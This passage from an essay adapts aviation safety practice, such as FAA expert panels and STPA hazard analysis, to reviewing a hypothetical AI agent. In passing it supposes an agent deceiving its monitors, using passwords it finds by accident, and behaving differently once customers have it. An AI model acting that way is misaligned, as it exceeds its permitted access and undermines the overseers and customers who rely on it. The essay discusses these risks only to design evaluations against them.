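Aviation companies have secrets too. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues point out in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* that manufacturers help accident investigators even though official reports routinely publish detailed flight data. The companies accept this because another accident of the same kind would damage public confidence in all of them. That openness comes after an accident, however, and the FAA makes outside experts on its cross-agency teams sign non-disclosure agreements beforehand. A better reply is that the secrets a panel member needs to know depend on that member's role.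 The person from the hosting company has to know what Larkfield's agent can reach, how to recognize it and how to stop it, but not how Larkfield trained it. A member judging whether the agent would deceive its monitors needs much more information, and withholding it could leave that person as poorly informed as the FAA's engineers were about the MAX.

Speed is a more practical difficulty. McDermid and colleagues observe that traditional safety engineers focus on the single decision to put a system into service and look less closely at later updates. AI developers change their models much faster, and customers can adapt them further. Evaluators usually get short notice before a release, which would leave little time to find a hosting expert and explain the product.

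The meeting can be short. The FAA's panel on visual separation met for three days. Preparation takes longer, but much of it can happen before the model is finished. Mylius argues that developers can reuse much of an STPA from one product to the next, and that the map shows which controls a change affects. Larkfield could keep the same members on call and ask them by email about small updates, much as the FAA does with small local changes. Any member could demand a full meeting. Larkfield should be wary of deciding for itself that an update is small, since Boeing's extension of its flight-control software to low speeds was also an update.

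Few people understand both advanced AI and safety engineering, and most of them work for the developers. Mylius says that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. He also expects AI models to take over part of the analysis, though he cites a 2025 review that describes their use in safety arguments as experimental. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that analyzes hazards. After each major section, the model must ask the engineer what to add, remove or explain. It should also state that it may have missed hazards and ask the engineer to name more.

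This saves some work, but the engineer still has to know what is missing. People who start from someone else's list tend to stay close to it, so the engineer should write down some hazards before reading the model's list. The shortage also matters less for seats that appear only on the wider list. For example, thousands of people know what happens when automated traffic overwhelms a small website, and they don't need a doctorate in machine learning to fill such a seat.

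The objection about unlimited uses is harder to answer. Larkfield can't list everything its customers will ask the agent to do. The practitioners interviewed in 2022 had the same doubt about language models. Even simple hardware raises the problem. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric car motor that a manufacturer might fit at every wheel, only at the back, or in some other arrangement. They found that allowing for all of these was more complicated than analyzing one actual design.

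One reply is to review particular uses. For the image tools, Rismani and colleagues considered "use of the demo" too vague and looked instead at a filmmaker producing and publishing a storyboard. Larkfield could review three uses, such as collecting invoices, updating a hospital's staff rota and repairing a company's website, with a different customer at each meeting. It could also limit the agent's tools, which are finite in number, unlike its tasks. If the agent can't send money, the panel doesn't have to imagine every payment it might make. Hazards would remain in the uses nobody picked, so Larkfield would have to watch how customers use the agent and reconvene the panel when a new use becomes common. The objection is therefore partly right, and a single meeting before release would cover less for an AI agent than for a taxiway.

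Finally, experts disagree about new systems, and a majority vote can hide why they disagree. Suppose five members of Larkfield's panel think the agent would almost never use a password it found by accident, and three think it would do so every week. Under the FAA's majority rule, the rating might depend largely on whom Larkfield invited.

McCormick and colleagues recommend looking for the different assumptions, models or methods behind such a disagreement. Perhaps the five assume that the agent will do only what the customer asks, while the three expect it to try anything that completes the task. Larkfield could test this by leaving passwords around an artificial network and counting how often the agent uses them. Even a good test would leave some uncertainty, since a model may behave differently once customers have it. When a design goes beyond what experts can reliably judge, McCormick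 and colleagues advise introducing it in steps and monitoring it closely. Their example is a crop-spraying aircraft with no pilot, which might be safe if it stays over a field that people stay out of. Larkfield could similarly begin with a few dozen websites whose owners have agreed to take part and have a number to call.
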